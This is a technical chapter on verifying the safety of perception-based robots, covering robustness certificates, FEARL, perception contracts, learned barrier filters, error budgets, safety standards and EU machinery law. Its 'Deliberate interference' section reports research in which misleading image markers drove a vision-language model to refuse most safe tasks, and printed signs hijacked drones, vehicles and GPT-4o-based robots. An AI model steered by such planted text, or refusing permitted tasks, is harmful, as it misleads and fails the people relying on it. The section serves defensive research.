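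Instead of formally defining an object such as a laptop, an engineer could model the sensor that observes it. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) discusses two kinds of sensor model. Physical models of a camera or laser scanner are simple enough to analyse but leave out effects such as reflected beams. Learned models that generate images capture more, but verifying them pixel by pixel scales badly, and nobody knows how closely they match the real world. Proving that a language model's list of rules is complete is similarly difficult, because it would require a formal definition of every hazard.

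### Certificates around one point cloud

The set of point clouds that differ only slightly from one measured cloud is easier to define. A robustness certificate proves that a classifier gives the same label to every cloud in that set.

*PointCert* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2023) divides a point cloud into groups, classifies each group separately and outputs the most common label. A hash of each point's coordinates determines its group, so adding or deleting a point affects only one group. Suppose 300 of 400 groups are classified as "laptop" and 60 as "book", the second most common label. Changing one group reduces the lead of 240 by at most two, so "laptop" still wins after up to 120 additions or deletions, if ties go to "laptop". Moving a point can affect two groups, the one it leaves and the one it enters, so the guarantee covers up to 60 moved points.

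This certificate has no statistical error. On the ModelNet40 benchmark, 79% of the test clouds had the correct label and provably kept it under any change to at most 50 points. Two earlier methods certified none at that level. However, the hash changes with the slightest movement, so if sensor noise shifts every point by a tenth of a millimetre, every point counts as changed.

Other certificates cover different changes.

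| Certificate | What may change | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | A limited number of points, in any way | Same label, with certainty |
| Zhou and colleagues | Every point, by a small distance | Same label, up to a distance computed for each cloud |
| *Robustness Certification for Point Cloud Models* | Rotation, shearing, twisting, tapering | Same label for rotations up to 5° around two axes or 3° around three |
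| *TPC* | Similar deformations | Correct label for any rotation within 10° in 69.2% of cases, with a probabilistic guarantee |

*Certified L2-Norm Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition in the Frequency Domain* (Zhou, Wang and Chen, 2025) also uses a vote, but it groups points by their role in the overall shape, so a small movement should leave most groups with the same members. The points in those groups still shift slightly, so the certificate also depends on the classifier tolerating these shifts.

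*Robustness Certification for Point Cloud Models* (2021) splits the range of rotation angles into small pieces, and the number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of rotation axes. *TPC* (2022) instead applies random transformations and certifies the resulting smoothed classifier. Both methods cover slight tilts, but a laptop on a table may face any direction.

A certificate proves that a label is stable, not that it is correct. If the classifier labels the laptop "book", the certificate proves that it would also label similar point clouds "book". Researchers can count correct labels on a benchmark because people have supplied the answers, but a robot in a kitchen has no answers to compare with. The certificates cover only small perturbations, so they don't apply when the laptop's whole lid is hidden. Brunke and colleagues' software couldn't use them directly, since it gets its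 labels by running CLIP on images.

A bug or a rounding error in the certifying program could also produce a false certificate. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) addresses this with a certifier whose code comes with a formal proof. The certifier handles dense ReLU networks, but some floating-point problems remain.

### FEARL verifies only the last, small network

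FEARL, which Corsi and colleagues published in June 2026, leaves the large model unverified and restricts what it can do. The large model is a controller, such as a vision-language-action model, that receives the images and the instruction and outputs a context vector z of 12 to 128 numbers, each between −1 and 1. A safety module receives z and a vector s of readings from a range or position sensor, and chooses the action. The module has only two layers of 32 units, so a verifier can analyse it.

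The property to verify has the form

if s lies in region R, then the module does not choose an action that is unsafe in R, for any z.

The property has to hold for every context vector z, however misleading, even when the controller mistakes a wall for a doorway.

For indoor navigation, s contains 11 laser distances spread over the 180° in front of a wheeled robot, which can turn left, turn right or drive forward. One of the five conditions forbids driving forward when the three middle distances are all below 0.2 m. The other four forbid driving forward or turning towards an obstacle on the left or right.

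The rules have gaps that verification can't detect. The rays are 18° apart, so a table leg 5 cm wide and 20 cm straight ahead blocks only the middle ray. None of the five conditions then applies, and a verified module may still drive into the leg. In a narrow dead end, with obstacles close on both sides, the conditions forbid all three actions.

### What "certified" means in FEARL

The verification tool, ε-ProVe, divides the module's possible inputs into boxes and tests randomly sampled points in each. It accepts a box if the samples indicate that the whole box is safe, and splits mixed boxes further. Corsi and colleagues used 3,500 samples and at most 20 successive splits. With 99.99% confidence, at most 0.5% of the accepted boxes' volume violates the property. This guarantee is weaker than the proof for the tiny network, which covered every input.

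How weak the bound is depends on where the violations are. Over the full range of laser readings, from 0 to 3 m, the five conditions apply to less than 1% of the volume. The boxes for the custom indoor controller fill 78.9% of the input domain, so the 0.5% allowance is about 0.4% of the domain. Under the bound alone, the controller could take a forbidden action for about 40% of the readings where one is forbidden.

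The theorem about the running robot also multiplies the 0.5% by the highest density with which the robot visits any part of the input domain. If the robot spread its time evenly over just 1% of the domain, that density would be 100 and the bound would allow violations in 39% of steps.

During operation, the robot carries out the module's action without checking it if the input lies in an accepted box. Otherwise, a shield replaces the action if it is unsafe. The table shows the simulation results.

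| Task | Certified share of inputs | Verification time | Violations without shield | Success without shield | Success with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D playground | 99.4% | 23 s | 0.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Indoor, custom controller | 78.9% | 25 min | 1.3% | 73.1% | 71.3% |
| Indoor, vision-language-action model | 91.2% | 45 min | 2.7% | 80.1% | 68.2% |
| Outdoor, four-legged robot | 82.7% | 55 min | 1.6% | 89.6% | 87.2% |

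With the shield, no task had any violations. The vision-language-action model's task success fell by 12 points, even though the shield replaced only 1.13% of its actions.

On a real wheeled robot, the shielded policy had no collisions in 18 episodes, while the unshielded one collided in 27.8% of episodes. Both reached the goal 61.1% of the time. Having no collisions in 18 episodes is consistent with a collision rate of up to 15%. For this robot, Corsi and colleagues reduced the number of samples to 100 and stated a confidence of 97.6%. If 0.5% of a region is unsafe, 100 random samples have a 61% chance of missing the unsafe part entirely, so sampling alone would not support that figure.

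### What the sensor has to supply

FEARL protects against any error in z but not against errors in s. To guarantee that the robot avoids actual collisions, the sensor would have to detect every obstacle in the robot's way and overestimate its distance by no more than a known amount. The reading would also have to be recent.

The preprocessing on the real robot doesn't ensure this. If a ray has no valid reading, the software sets it to 3 m, the maximum. A glass door that returns no light therefore looks like open space, and the verified module may steer the robot towards it. Setting missing readings to zero would be safer but would often stop the robot for no reason.

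Averaging can hide an obstacle too. Each ray's distance is the mean of the distances measured by up to five neighbouring laser beams. If one beam hits a chair leg at 0.15 m and the other four hit a wall at 2 m, the mean is 1.63 m. The software then averages the last three to five scans, taken ten times a second. If an obstacle appears 0.15 m in front of a robot that had measured 3 m of free space, the five-scan average takes half a second to fall below 0.2 m. At its simulated top speed of 0.25 m/s, the robot covers about 12 cm in that time.

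The laser also scans a single horizontal plane, so it can miss a tabletop that juts out above it.

### Why the laptop rule doesn't fit

A range sensor gives the same reading for a laptop and a tray of the same shape. In FEARL, only z could carry the difference to the safety module. But the property must hold for every z, so it has to forbid the space above both objects or above neither. Similarly, Corsi and colleagues say they can't express the rule that a robot should not put a glass cup near the edge of a table.

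The method suits rules about distance, speed or workspace limits, which don't depend on what an object is. An engineer could add the label to s and verify that the module never carries water above anything labelled "laptop". The proof about the module would be sound, but it would rely on the label as a trusted sensor reading, so the errors described in the chapter on labels would become sensor failures.

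### Perception contracts

A perception contract allows the perception network to be wrong by a stated amount and asks whether the controller can cope. For each true state x, the contract M(x) is the set of outputs the network may give. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, state the two conditions it must meet on a safe set R:

- Conformance: at every state in R and in every covered environment, the network's output lies in M(x).
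- Correctness: whichever output in M(x) the controller receives, its command keeps the next state in R.

Correctness involves only the controller, the robot's motion and M, so an engineer can prove it without analysing the network. Conformance depends on the network and the world, so in practice researchers check it on data.

The earlier 3 cm margin for the cup is a simple contract in which M contains every gap within 3 cm of the true one, and the tightened speed limit ensures correctness. A contract can vary with position and lighting, for example allowing 1 cm of error in daylight and 5 cm in glare.

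*Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (2021) applied this approach to lane keeping and to a farm robot that hits the corn if it drifts more than 22.8 cm from the middle of the row. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) extended it to an aircraft landing on a runway and a drone flying through gates. The method also finds conditions in which safety may fail, such as a low sun, which could help an operator decide when not to use the robot.

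A running robot can't look up M(x) because x is unknown. It can instead use the contract in reverse to find which states could have produced the current output. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) did this for safe control. Miao and colleagues trained a network to generate these possible states, and their controller acts as if the riskiest one were true. For the cup, that would be the state with the smallest gap.

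The tests used a simulated car that follows a lane and keeps its distance from the car ahead. Three road shapes, six weather conditions and three controllers gave 54 scenarios. With true positions, all 54 were safe, but with the perception networks only nine were. The correction made 33 of the other 45 safe and lengthened those drives by 2.8% on average.

The theorem covers every scenario in which conformance holds, but in the 12 scenarios that remained unsafe, the true state was sometimes outside the generated set. On held-out data, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time. As with the taxiing robot, that rate for single observations is far from a guarantee for a whole drive.

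Geng and colleagues instead use conformal calibration to bound the error over whole runs. They then compute every state the robot could reach if the error stays within those bounds. Their example is a one-tenth-scale racing car that takes a corner using laser readings. The error is largest near the corner, so they divide the floor into regions and bound the error separately in each.

The best version kept the car at least 21 cm from the walls for 50 steps, or five seconds, with 95% confidence over the starting positions and perception errors. The result assumes a known motion model in which the tyres don't slip.

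Verification took 211 hours. The car always steers fully left or fully right, depending on the sign of the estimated error. Whenever the error could have either sign, the calculation must follow both possibilities, so the number of branches can double at every step. The software merged similar branches to keep at most 300. Keeping at most 25 cut the time to 49 hours but reduced the provable clearance to 9 cm. An arm that receives new rules for every table would need much faster verification, or a contract that engineers can verify once for a whole family of scenes.

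### Safe sets that a network learns

Whether a moving robot is safe depends on speeds and headings as well as distance. A car one metre from another may have plenty of time to turn or none at all. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory, accounts for this by computing a value V for each state, defined as the smallest future clearance if the robot takes the best evasive action. The state is safe if V is positive.

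The exact calculation uses a grid of states. For three cars with three coordinates each, 80 grid points per coordinate would give about 10¹⁷ states. Kim, Sharpless and colleagues (2025), in *Reachability Barrier Networks*, train a neural network to approximate the solution of the equation

0 = min{ l − V, ∂V/∂t + max over u of ∇V·f(x, u) + γV },

where l is the present clearance, f gives the motion under the command u, and γ sets how fast V may fall. The first term keeps V from exceeding the present clearance. The second means that the best command can always satisfy dV/dt ≥ −γV, which is the barrier condition with α(V) = γV. The network's output is smooth, so a filter can use its slope.

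A trained network solves the equation only approximately, and a small error near V = 0 can make an unsafe state appear safe. Kim and colleagues therefore ran simulations from three million starting states and compared the predicted values with the smallest clearances that occurred. They used the differences to choose a correction δ and replaced V with V − δ. If δ is 5 cm, for example, a state with a predicted value of 4 cm no longer counts as safe.

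Among states whose original value exceeds δ, the share that is truly unsafe is guaranteed to stay below a chosen rate, here between 0.5% and 1.5%. The table gives the share of simulated starts that each method misclassified for three settings of γ.

| Barrier function | Unsafe starts counted as safe | Safe starts counted as unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Standard neural barrier function | 28.2–30.8% | 1.6–1.8% |
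| Reachability Barrier Network | 0.8–2.2% | 0.0% |
| The same, shifted by δ | 0.0% | 6.8–16.0% |

The shift eliminated the dangerous errors in this test but also removed some usable space. The guarantee is statistical and applies to sampled starting states. It doesn't prove that the filter keeps the shifted set invariant. Subtracting a constant from V doesn't change its slope, so any error in the slope remains, and the filter uses the slope to choose its command. The filter also steers the robot towards places where there may have been few samples.

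Three small wheeled robots then drove for five minutes at each setting of γ, apparently with the unshifted network. They collided once at γ = 0, twice at 0.5 and nine times at 1. Some of these collisions happened outside the area the network was trained for, but four of the nine at the highest setting happened inside it. With the standard neural barrier function, the robots collided 13, 21 and 30 times.

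Kim and colleagues assume that the motion model and the constraints are known in advance, and a motion-capture system supplied the robots' positions. Training took about seven hours, which is too long for a rule that a language model writes when the gripper closes on a cup. An engineer would have to train one network beforehand that covers many possible constraints.

### Filters that read the constraint as a sentence

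In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (August 2026), Tabbara, Yang and Sibai train a filter of this kind. It receives two camera views, the joint state and a sentence such as "avoid the milk box". The vision-language part of π0.5 turns these inputs into a single list of 2,048 numbers, the latent representation. A second network, the critic, uses it to estimate how safe a proposed action is if the robot acts as safely as it can afterwards. If the estimate is too low, the filter samples other actions and picks the one closest to the original from those the critic rates as safe.

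The critic learns by trial and error in a simulator that measures the true distance to the forbidden object, so the filter needs no map or generated geometry after training. The table compares the filter that uses images with a version that receives the true positions, over the same 50 scenes for each task.

| Task and measure | No filter | True positions | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a block: collisions | 76% | 46% | 46% |
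| Moving a block: success | 100% | 60% | 40% |
| Wiping a table: collisions | 84% | 48% | 72% |
| Wiping a table: dirt removed | 62% | 9% | 6% |
| Stacking three blocks: correct order | 0% | 82% | 80% |
| Stacking four blocks: correct order | 0% | 94% | 64% |

The sentence does affect the filter's behaviour. In a separate test, the controller steered the arm towards each of two objects in turn. The arm touched the forbidden object in 26% of runs and the permitted one in 74%. With objects absent from training, collisions with the forbidden object rose to 52%. Better perception alone would not fix the problem, because the filter still collided in almost half the scenes when it was given true positions.

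Tabbara and colleagues state that the filter does not guarantee that the robot obeys the sentence. They report empirical rates, and only for sentences about avoiding or grasping a named object. A user could type "do not carry water above the laptop", but nobody has tested whether this filter would enforce it.

Training on such rules would also require a reliable way to recognise violations, because a spill is harder to define than a distance. Tabbara and colleagues asked eleven vision-language models whether an image showed that the robot had disturbed a forbidden object. The most accurate model overall, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, recognised 56.4% of the violations and 95.2% of the safe images. Two models recognised no violations. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon were not tested.

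A calibrated correction like δ could in principle give the language-conditioned critic a statistical guarantee. For the three cars, the correction excluded up to 16% of starts to remove errors that affected about 2%. A critic whose filter still lets the arm collide in 46% of scenes would probably need a correction so large that the robot could hardly move.

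## What a claim about the whole robot would require

Each method described so far limits one kind of error, such as a fitted shape that is too small or a wrong label. The laptop's owner wants to know how likely the robot is to ruin the laptop for any reason. An engineer can combine the separate limits into one figure if they all count the same thing.

### Adding up the error rates

Suppose an engineer has calibrated the software on rooms like those where the robot will work. In a new room, there is at most a 5% chance that part of an obstacle lies outside the fitted shapes, at most a 5% chance that some object's label set lacks the true label, and at most a 1% chance that the language model leaves out a needed rule.

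By the union bound, the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. Here the sum is 11%, so a new room is free of all three errors with probability at least 89%. If the region for each rule is also large enough and the claims about control hold, the robot stays safe in such a room.

The union bound holds however the errors are related, which matters because the same dim, cluttered room can cause both a bad shape and a wrong label. The share of rooms with an error could range from 5%, if the errors overlapped as much as possible, to 11%, if they never overlapped. Assuming independence would barely improve the guarantee, raising the share of error-free rooms from 89% to 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.99 = 89.3%.

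The engineer can measure the 1% for rules by giving the language model the correct labels. Rooms with a wrong label already count towards the 5% for labels, so the rules only matter in rooms where every label is correct. The union bound also applies to the confidence in each figure. If each of the three limits holds with 99% confidence over the draw of the calibration rooms, all three hold together with at least 97% confidence.

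The engineer can also use the same sum in reverse, as an error budget. To keep the total at 5%, they might allow 2% for shapes, 2% for labels and 1% for rules. The best split depends on how much each reduction would restrict the robot. Halving the 2% for shapes could add several centimetres to every margin, while halving the 1% for rules could forbid many more positions.

A single score can replace the sum. The software could tie the margin, the cut-off for labels and the cut-off for rules to one strictness setting, and score each calibration room by the lowest setting at which nothing is missing. With 400 rooms, using the 381st smallest score as the setting would cover shapes, labels and rules together in 95% of new rooms. But one hard-to-label object would raise the setting and so enlarge every margin too.

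### One unit for every percentage

The engineer can add the three figures because each is a share of rooms. The results in earlier chapters use several different units.

| Result | What the percentage counts | Use in a sum over rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-view margin in *Perceive With Confidence* | Rooms | Add directly |
| Label sets of Sundarsingh and colleagues | Environments | Add directly |
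| State sets of Scarbro and colleagues | Camera images | Multiply by the number of images first |
| Label sets in CoSMO | Time steps, averaged over a long run | None for a single run |
| Accepted boxes in FEARL | Volume of possible inputs | None unless the engineer knows where the robot spends its time |

If labels are wrong in 5% of images and the robot uses 30 images in a run, the union bound on the chance of at least one labeling error in the run is 30 × 5% = 150%, which is uninformative because it exceeds 100%. Using this method to limit the chance to 5% would require an error rate of about 0.17% per image. CoSMO's long-run average error rate can't be converted into a limit for a single run this way, because most of the errors could fall in one run.

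Like the 85% in *Perceive With Confidence*, the 11% is a share of rooms, not of the trips in any one room. But if each robot in a fleet stays in one room and all the robots make the same number of trips, then on average at most 11% of the fleet's trips take place in rooms with an error.

The unit also needs a precise definition. The language model writes new rules when the robot swaps the cup for a candle, so a room that passed with the cup could fail with the candle. The engineer has to count as one unit either each combination of room and held object, or each room with everything the robot will carry there.

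### An agreed list of hazards

A 1% error rate for rules can't be interpreted until people agree on which rules a room needs. Suppose a review team lists 40 hazards, and the language model omits a needed rule in four of 400 rooms, an observed error rate of 1%. A second team then adds a rule against carrying water above printed photographs. If 60 of the rooms have photographs on the table and the model never proposes that rule, the error rate rises to at least 15%, although neither the model nor the rooms have changed.

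The claim about the whole robot therefore has to be that, with probability at least 89%, the constraints in a new room cover every hazard on a named list. The first team's list does not include damage to photographs, so a robot that ruined them would not contradict the claim. For this reason, the list should be fixed before the test, and people other than the software's developers should help write it.

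### Three million hours

A manufacturer could instead skip the separate claims, run the robot and count failures. If failures happen independently at a rate of λ per hour, the probability of seeing none in n hours is e^(−λn). Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound,

λ = ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n.

Establishing a bound of one failure per million hours takes about three million hours of operation without a failure. One robot running day and night would need 342 years, and 100 robots would need 3.4 years. A single failure would raise the requirement to 4.7 million hours.

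The hours also have to be independent, and hours in the same kitchen are not. If 1% of kitchens contain an object that the software always mislabels, there is a 37% chance that none of the 100 test kitchens contains one. The fleet could then complete its three million hours without a failure and still fail repeatedly in 1% of customers' homes.

A robot that works eight hours a day, in a new room each day, and has an error in 11% of rooms would average about 1.4 errors per 100 hours. That is 14,000 times the target of one per million hours. The rate of harm would be lower, because the robot won't always carry water over the laptop when the column is missing. To reach the target by calibration alone, the engineer would have to cut the error rate to eight in a million rooms, which takes at least 124,999 calibration rooms.

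### What the standards' failure rates measure

Functional-safety standards require rates of this size. They cover the parts of a machine that must work correctly to keep it safe, such as the emergency-stop circuit. ISO 13849 grades these parts by performance level (PL), from a to e, and a related standard, IEC 62061, uses safety integrity levels (SIL).

IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* lists the default performance levels (PL) and safety integrity levels (SIL) in the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots. By default, a protective stop, which halts the robot when a device such as a light curtain detects someone, must reach PL d or SIL 2. An emergency stop needs only PL c or SIL 1. A designer may depart from these defaults after a more extensive risk assessment. According to KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218*, one way to meet the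 requirement at SIL 2 is to keep the probability of dangerous failure below 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is fewer than about one failure in 2.3 million hours.

Confirming that rate by testing whole robots would take 6.8 million hours without a failure. Manufacturers instead calculate the rate from the failure rates of components such as relays, the redundancy between them and the share of faults that built-in diagnostics detect. This works because a relay's failure rate is much easier to measure than a robot's.

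The rate therefore describes how often broken hardware would disable the safety function. At 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, the chance of this over a year of 2,000 working hours is 0.09%. If the robot spends that year in one room, the engineer can add this to the 11%, for a total of 11.1%. Better relays would hardly change the total, because they would lower only the 0.09%, which does not cover whether the function has the right constraints.

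### Failures without a broken part

*Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC, 2024), a non-binding guidance document, distinguishes random hardware failures from systematic ones. A systematic failure has a definite cause in the design, and only changing the design or how people make or use the product removes it. A missing rule is a systematic failure. If the language model never associates water with photographs, every robot that uses the model has the same gap, and adding a second computer that runs the same model would not help.

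Standards control systematic failures mainly through the development process. Engineers write a specification, review the design against it and test each requirement. According to ISO/IEC's guidance, machine-learned functions depend less on a specification and more on data, so the guidance extends the usual measures.

A robot can also cause harm when no part has broken and the software runs as its developers intended. For example, the camera can work and CLIP can compute similarities correctly, but a closed laptop can still match the label "book" more closely than the label "laptop". ISO 21448 (2022), a standard for road vehicles, covers this kind of performance limit under the name "safety of the intended functionality", and one of its annexes discusses machine learning. Its approach fits the cup robot better than a hardware failure rate does, but the standard doesn't provide a list of household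 hazards or an acceptable error rate for labels.

According to ISO/IEC's guidance, mature functional-safety standards don't yet cover AI, and some forbid it. The guidance distinguishes AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions around an AI-controlled machine, and AI that helps engineers design safety functions. A semantic filter doesn't fit neatly into any one category. Its quadratic program is conventional software around a learned policy, but the constraints come from neural networks, and the language model does at run time what a safety engineer would normally do during design.

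The ISO/IEC TS 22440 series of technical specifications is meant to follow the guidance. The draft of *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* (ISO/IEC) contains examples, and its comment period closed in April 2026. The scope published by BSI, the British standards body, includes conventional safety functions around AI systems and the effect of security threats on safety.

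### Semantic hazards in ISO 10218

ISO 10218 leaves semantic hazards to the company that installs the robot. The introduction to *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (ISO, 2025) says that no list can include every significant hazard, because robots have so many applications. It also says that the danger depends on what the robot carries, and contrasts a hot metal bolt, which is small but harmful, with a box of paper tissues, which is large but harmless. The installer is supposed to know what the robot will handle and assess the risk before the robot starts work, but what a household robot is handling isn't known until its gripper closes on the object.

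The standard wouldn't apply to that robot anyway. It covers workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access, and the first part, *Robotics* (ISO, 2025), excludes service robots and household consumer products. A factory robot that carries hot bolts past cardboard boxes would be within scope.

### European law from January 2027

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. Its technical requirements define a hazard as a potential source of injury or damage to health. A knife passing close to someone's face meets this definition, but water above a laptop meets it only if it could hurt somebody, for example through an electric shock. The Regulation's first article also mentions the protection of property, but only "where appropriate".

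The EU Machinery Regulation may not cover some of these robots. It excludes machines built for temporary research use in laboratories, and household appliances that come under the EU's rules for low-voltage or radio equipment. Which law applies to a kitchen robot could depend on whether it counts as a household appliance.

The Regulation treats learned safety functions as high-risk in the robots it covers. An outside body must assess safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", according to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*. The Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", and Cristal Standards (2025) points out that this leaves it unclear whether a model that stops learning before sale is included. CLIP and GPT-4o keep the same weights from one scene to the next, but the constraints built from their output change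 with each scene, and CoSMO's dictionary of labels grows while the robot works.

One requirement that directly affects generated rules is that the manufacturer must establish the limits of each safety function in advance. Neither the operators nor the machine itself may change the machine's settings or rules if the change could lead to a hazardous situation. A manufacturer might comply by fixing core constraints on speed, force and workspace, and letting the language model add rules but never relax the core constraints. But an added rule can leave the quadratic program without a solution, so the software would also need to drop generated rules before core constraints.

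The Regulation also requires that an autonomous machine stay within its defined task and space, that people can correct it at any time, and that its software record safety-related decisions and keep the data for a year. For a semantic filter, a useful record would include the label sets, the generated rules and the value of each h. Without these, an investigator couldn't tell whether a rule was missing or a column was badly placed.

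In July 2026, the European Union decided that most of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems would reach machines through the Machinery Regulation instead of applying directly. The European Commission has to add matching requirements to the Regulation that apply by 2 August 2028. Manufacturers who follow a harmonised standard are legally presumed to comply, but EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) notes that no such standards for AI exist under the Regulation yet. Under an interim rule reproduced in *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, standards harmonised under the AI Act can provide that presumption for AI in machines. According to IBF Solutions, the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 became harmonised on 7 September 2026, but under the old Directive.

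None of these texts specifies which objects must not pass above which others. The Machinery Regulation comes closest, because it requires the manufacturer to identify the hazards of intended use and foreseeable misuse, including semantic hazards that could injure someone. The laptop's safety depends largely on a list the manufacturer chooses to write.

### Deliberate interference

Calibration measures how often errors happen in rooms that nobody has set up to cause errors. Someone who wants the robot to fail can place misleading text or objects in a room, which then no longer resembles the calibration rooms in the way the proof requires. Labels that fail in 5% of ordinary rooms could fail in every room this person prepares. The union bound remains valid, but the engineer no longer knows the failure probabilities to add.

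*SAVeS* (Hinojosa, Grange and Ghanem, 2026) added misleading markers to images of household scenes and asked vision-language models whether a robot could safely carry out an instruction. With one model, false refusals in safe scenes rose from 14.9% to 80.6%. In unsafe scenes, the same model refused 83.6% of the tasks but never named the actual hazard. A refusal for the wrong reason may still be safe, but a filter that turned such answers into forbidden regions would keep the robot away from the wrong object. The markers were edits to the images, so the test doesn't measure the effect of physical objects.

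Researchers at the University of California, Santa Cruz, and Johns Hopkins University also tested printed signs in the physical world. *Simple printed signs can hijack self-driving cars and robots*, in The Brighter Side of News, reports success rates of up to 95.5% for object tracking from the air, 81.8% for driverless vehicles and 68.1% for landing drones. One of the models tested was GPT-4o, which also wrote the rules in Brunke and colleagues' experiments. In those experiments it received only text with object names from a fixed list, so it could not read a sign in the room directly, although a misleading object could still change which names it received. Systems such as CORE, which show the camera image to the model that judges the hazards, are more exposed to such signs.

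Guarantees that cover every input in a stated set are more robust because they don't depend on how often each input occurs. A safety module verified to satisfy its distance rules for every context vector also satisfies them for a manipulated one. A 3 cm margin is still enough if the error stays below 3 cm, whatever its cause. This is another reason to keep the core constraints independent of labels and language.

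The Machinery Regulation requires control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties, where appropriate to the risks. To meet this requirement, a manufacturer would have to supplement its calibration data with tests in which people try to mislead the robot. It would also have to either limit who can rearrange the room or exclude deliberate interference from the claim.

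### What the software can monitor while the robot works

Some premises of the guarantee can fail after the robot has started, and software can monitor for these failures. ISO/IEC's guidance lists detection mechanisms that trigger a switch and supervision functions that keep a system within safe limits. The barrier filter is a supervision function. The table shows what additional monitors could compare.

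| Problem | What the monitor compares |
|---|---|
| Someone has moved the laptop | New depth points with the space that the map marks as free |
| The map is too old | The time of the last image with a maximum age |
| The motors lag behind | Commanded and measured joint speeds |
| The constraints conflict | The solver's status at each time step |
| An "empty" cup is full | The weight in the gripper with that of an empty cup |
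| The language model has omitted a rule | Nothing |

The last row has no entry because a missing rule produces no unusual reading. A second language model could review the list, but it may miss the same rule as the first.

An engineer can count a monitor as lowering the total only after measuring how often it misses a problem. A monitor that catches 90% of shape errors in time would cut their contribution from 5% to 0.5%, and the total from 11% to 6.5%. To show with 95% confidence that the monitor misses no more than 10% of shape errors, the engineer needs to test it on 29 of them and see it catch every one. If one room in 20 has a shape error, finding 29 would take about 580 rooms. Engineers can create some errors on purpose, for example by moving the laptop after the scan, but these may be easier to detect than natural ones.

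False alarms matter too. A monitor that runs 45 times a second makes 162,000 checks an hour. If one check in a million raises a false alarm, the robot will interrupt its work about every six hours. Its response to an alarm therefore has to be safe even when the alarm is false.

### Stopping with a full cup

The usual response is to stop the arm as fast as possible, which could throw the water out of the cup. Take a cup 8 cm wide, filled to 1 cm below the rim. When it brakes at a rate a, the surface tilts, and the water at the front edge rises by 4 cm × a/g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. A sudden change in speed makes the water overshoot to about twice that height. It reaches the rim at

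a = g/8 ≈ 1.2 m/s².

At that rate, an arm moving at 0.50 m/s needs 10 cm to stop. The barrier condition already leaves enough room to stop when the arm moves towards the laptop. With the limit v = 2d, a cup 10 cm from the column can approach it at no more than 0.20 m/s and can stop gently in under 2 cm. But the condition doesn't limit motion along the column's edge, and it can't leave room to stop if the alarm means that the column is in the wrong place.

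A fallback for the cup would brake the arm at no more than about 1 m/s², keep the gripper level, and then hold the cup still, which is safe for a while even above a laptop. If the alarm doesn't clear, the arm would move the cup slowly to a set-down place that the software had checked before the gripper closed. If there is no such place, the robot shouldn't pick up the cup. The Machinery Regulation requires that a machine not drop what it is holding when the power fails, so the fallback also needs a spring or a brake that keeps the gripper closed.

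Stopping gently conflicts with protecting people. If a hand enters the arm's path, the protective stop has to act at once, and spilling water on the laptop is acceptable. If the cup holds hot coffee, the same stop could scald someone. The Regulation requires emergency stops to act as quickly as possible without creating additional risks, so for hot drinks the manufacturer may have to limit the arm's speed from the start.

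### Evidence for the cup and the laptop

For the arm that carries water past a laptop, the following evidence could support a claim about the whole robot. The figures use the error budget of 2% for shapes, 2% for labels and 1% for rules.

1. A description of the operating domain. It states the kinds of room, the lighting, the size of the table, the objects the arm may carry, its top speed, and whether people may move things while it works. It also states whether the claim covers deliberate interference. The robot must be able to detect when it is outside this domain and refuse to start.

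2. A hazard list with a date and the names of the people who agreed on it. Each entry gives the held object, the nearby object, the forbidden relation and the harm, for example "cup of water, laptop, above, short circuit". The list says how people can add to it after an accident or a near miss.

3. Calibration data from at least 568 rooms in the operating domain. With that many, the largest observed scores support all three limits together with 99% confidence. For each room, people record the true position, shape and label of every object, and the rules from the hazard list that apply. The same rooms can serve for all three limits, because the union bound doesn't need independence.

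4. Results of the spill tests that set the width of the column, including tests in which the arm brakes as hard as the filter can.

5. Proofs about the control software, with every premise written out. They show that the barrier condition holds between updates, that the arm can brake as hard as the condition requires, and that the chosen margin covers the stated sensor error. Before each pick-up, the software also checks that some command satisfies all the constraints for the new scene. For rules about distance and speed, a verifier can check a small safety module as well.

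6. Measured rates of missed problems and false alarms for each monitor, and the reliability calculation for the hardware that runs the filter and the stops.

7. Tests of the fallback with a full cup. If engineers trigger it at 299 independently chosen moments, including power cuts, and no water spills, the spill rate is below 1% with 95% confidence.

8. A plan for re-verification after every change to the perception model, the language model or the prompt. A new version changes the scores, so the engineer has to recompute every margin and cut-off. Stored scans make this possible without new visits. Asking 209 questions five times for each of 568 rooms would take about 15 days at 2.11 seconds per query, or under four hours with 100 queries at a time. Developers who have used these rooms to choose between versions need fresh rooms for the final calibration. If the language model runs on another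 company's servers, the contract has to fix its version. The manufacturer shouldn't wait for the law to trigger this work, because the Machinery Regulation's definition of a "substantial modification" leaves out changes that the manufacturer has planned.
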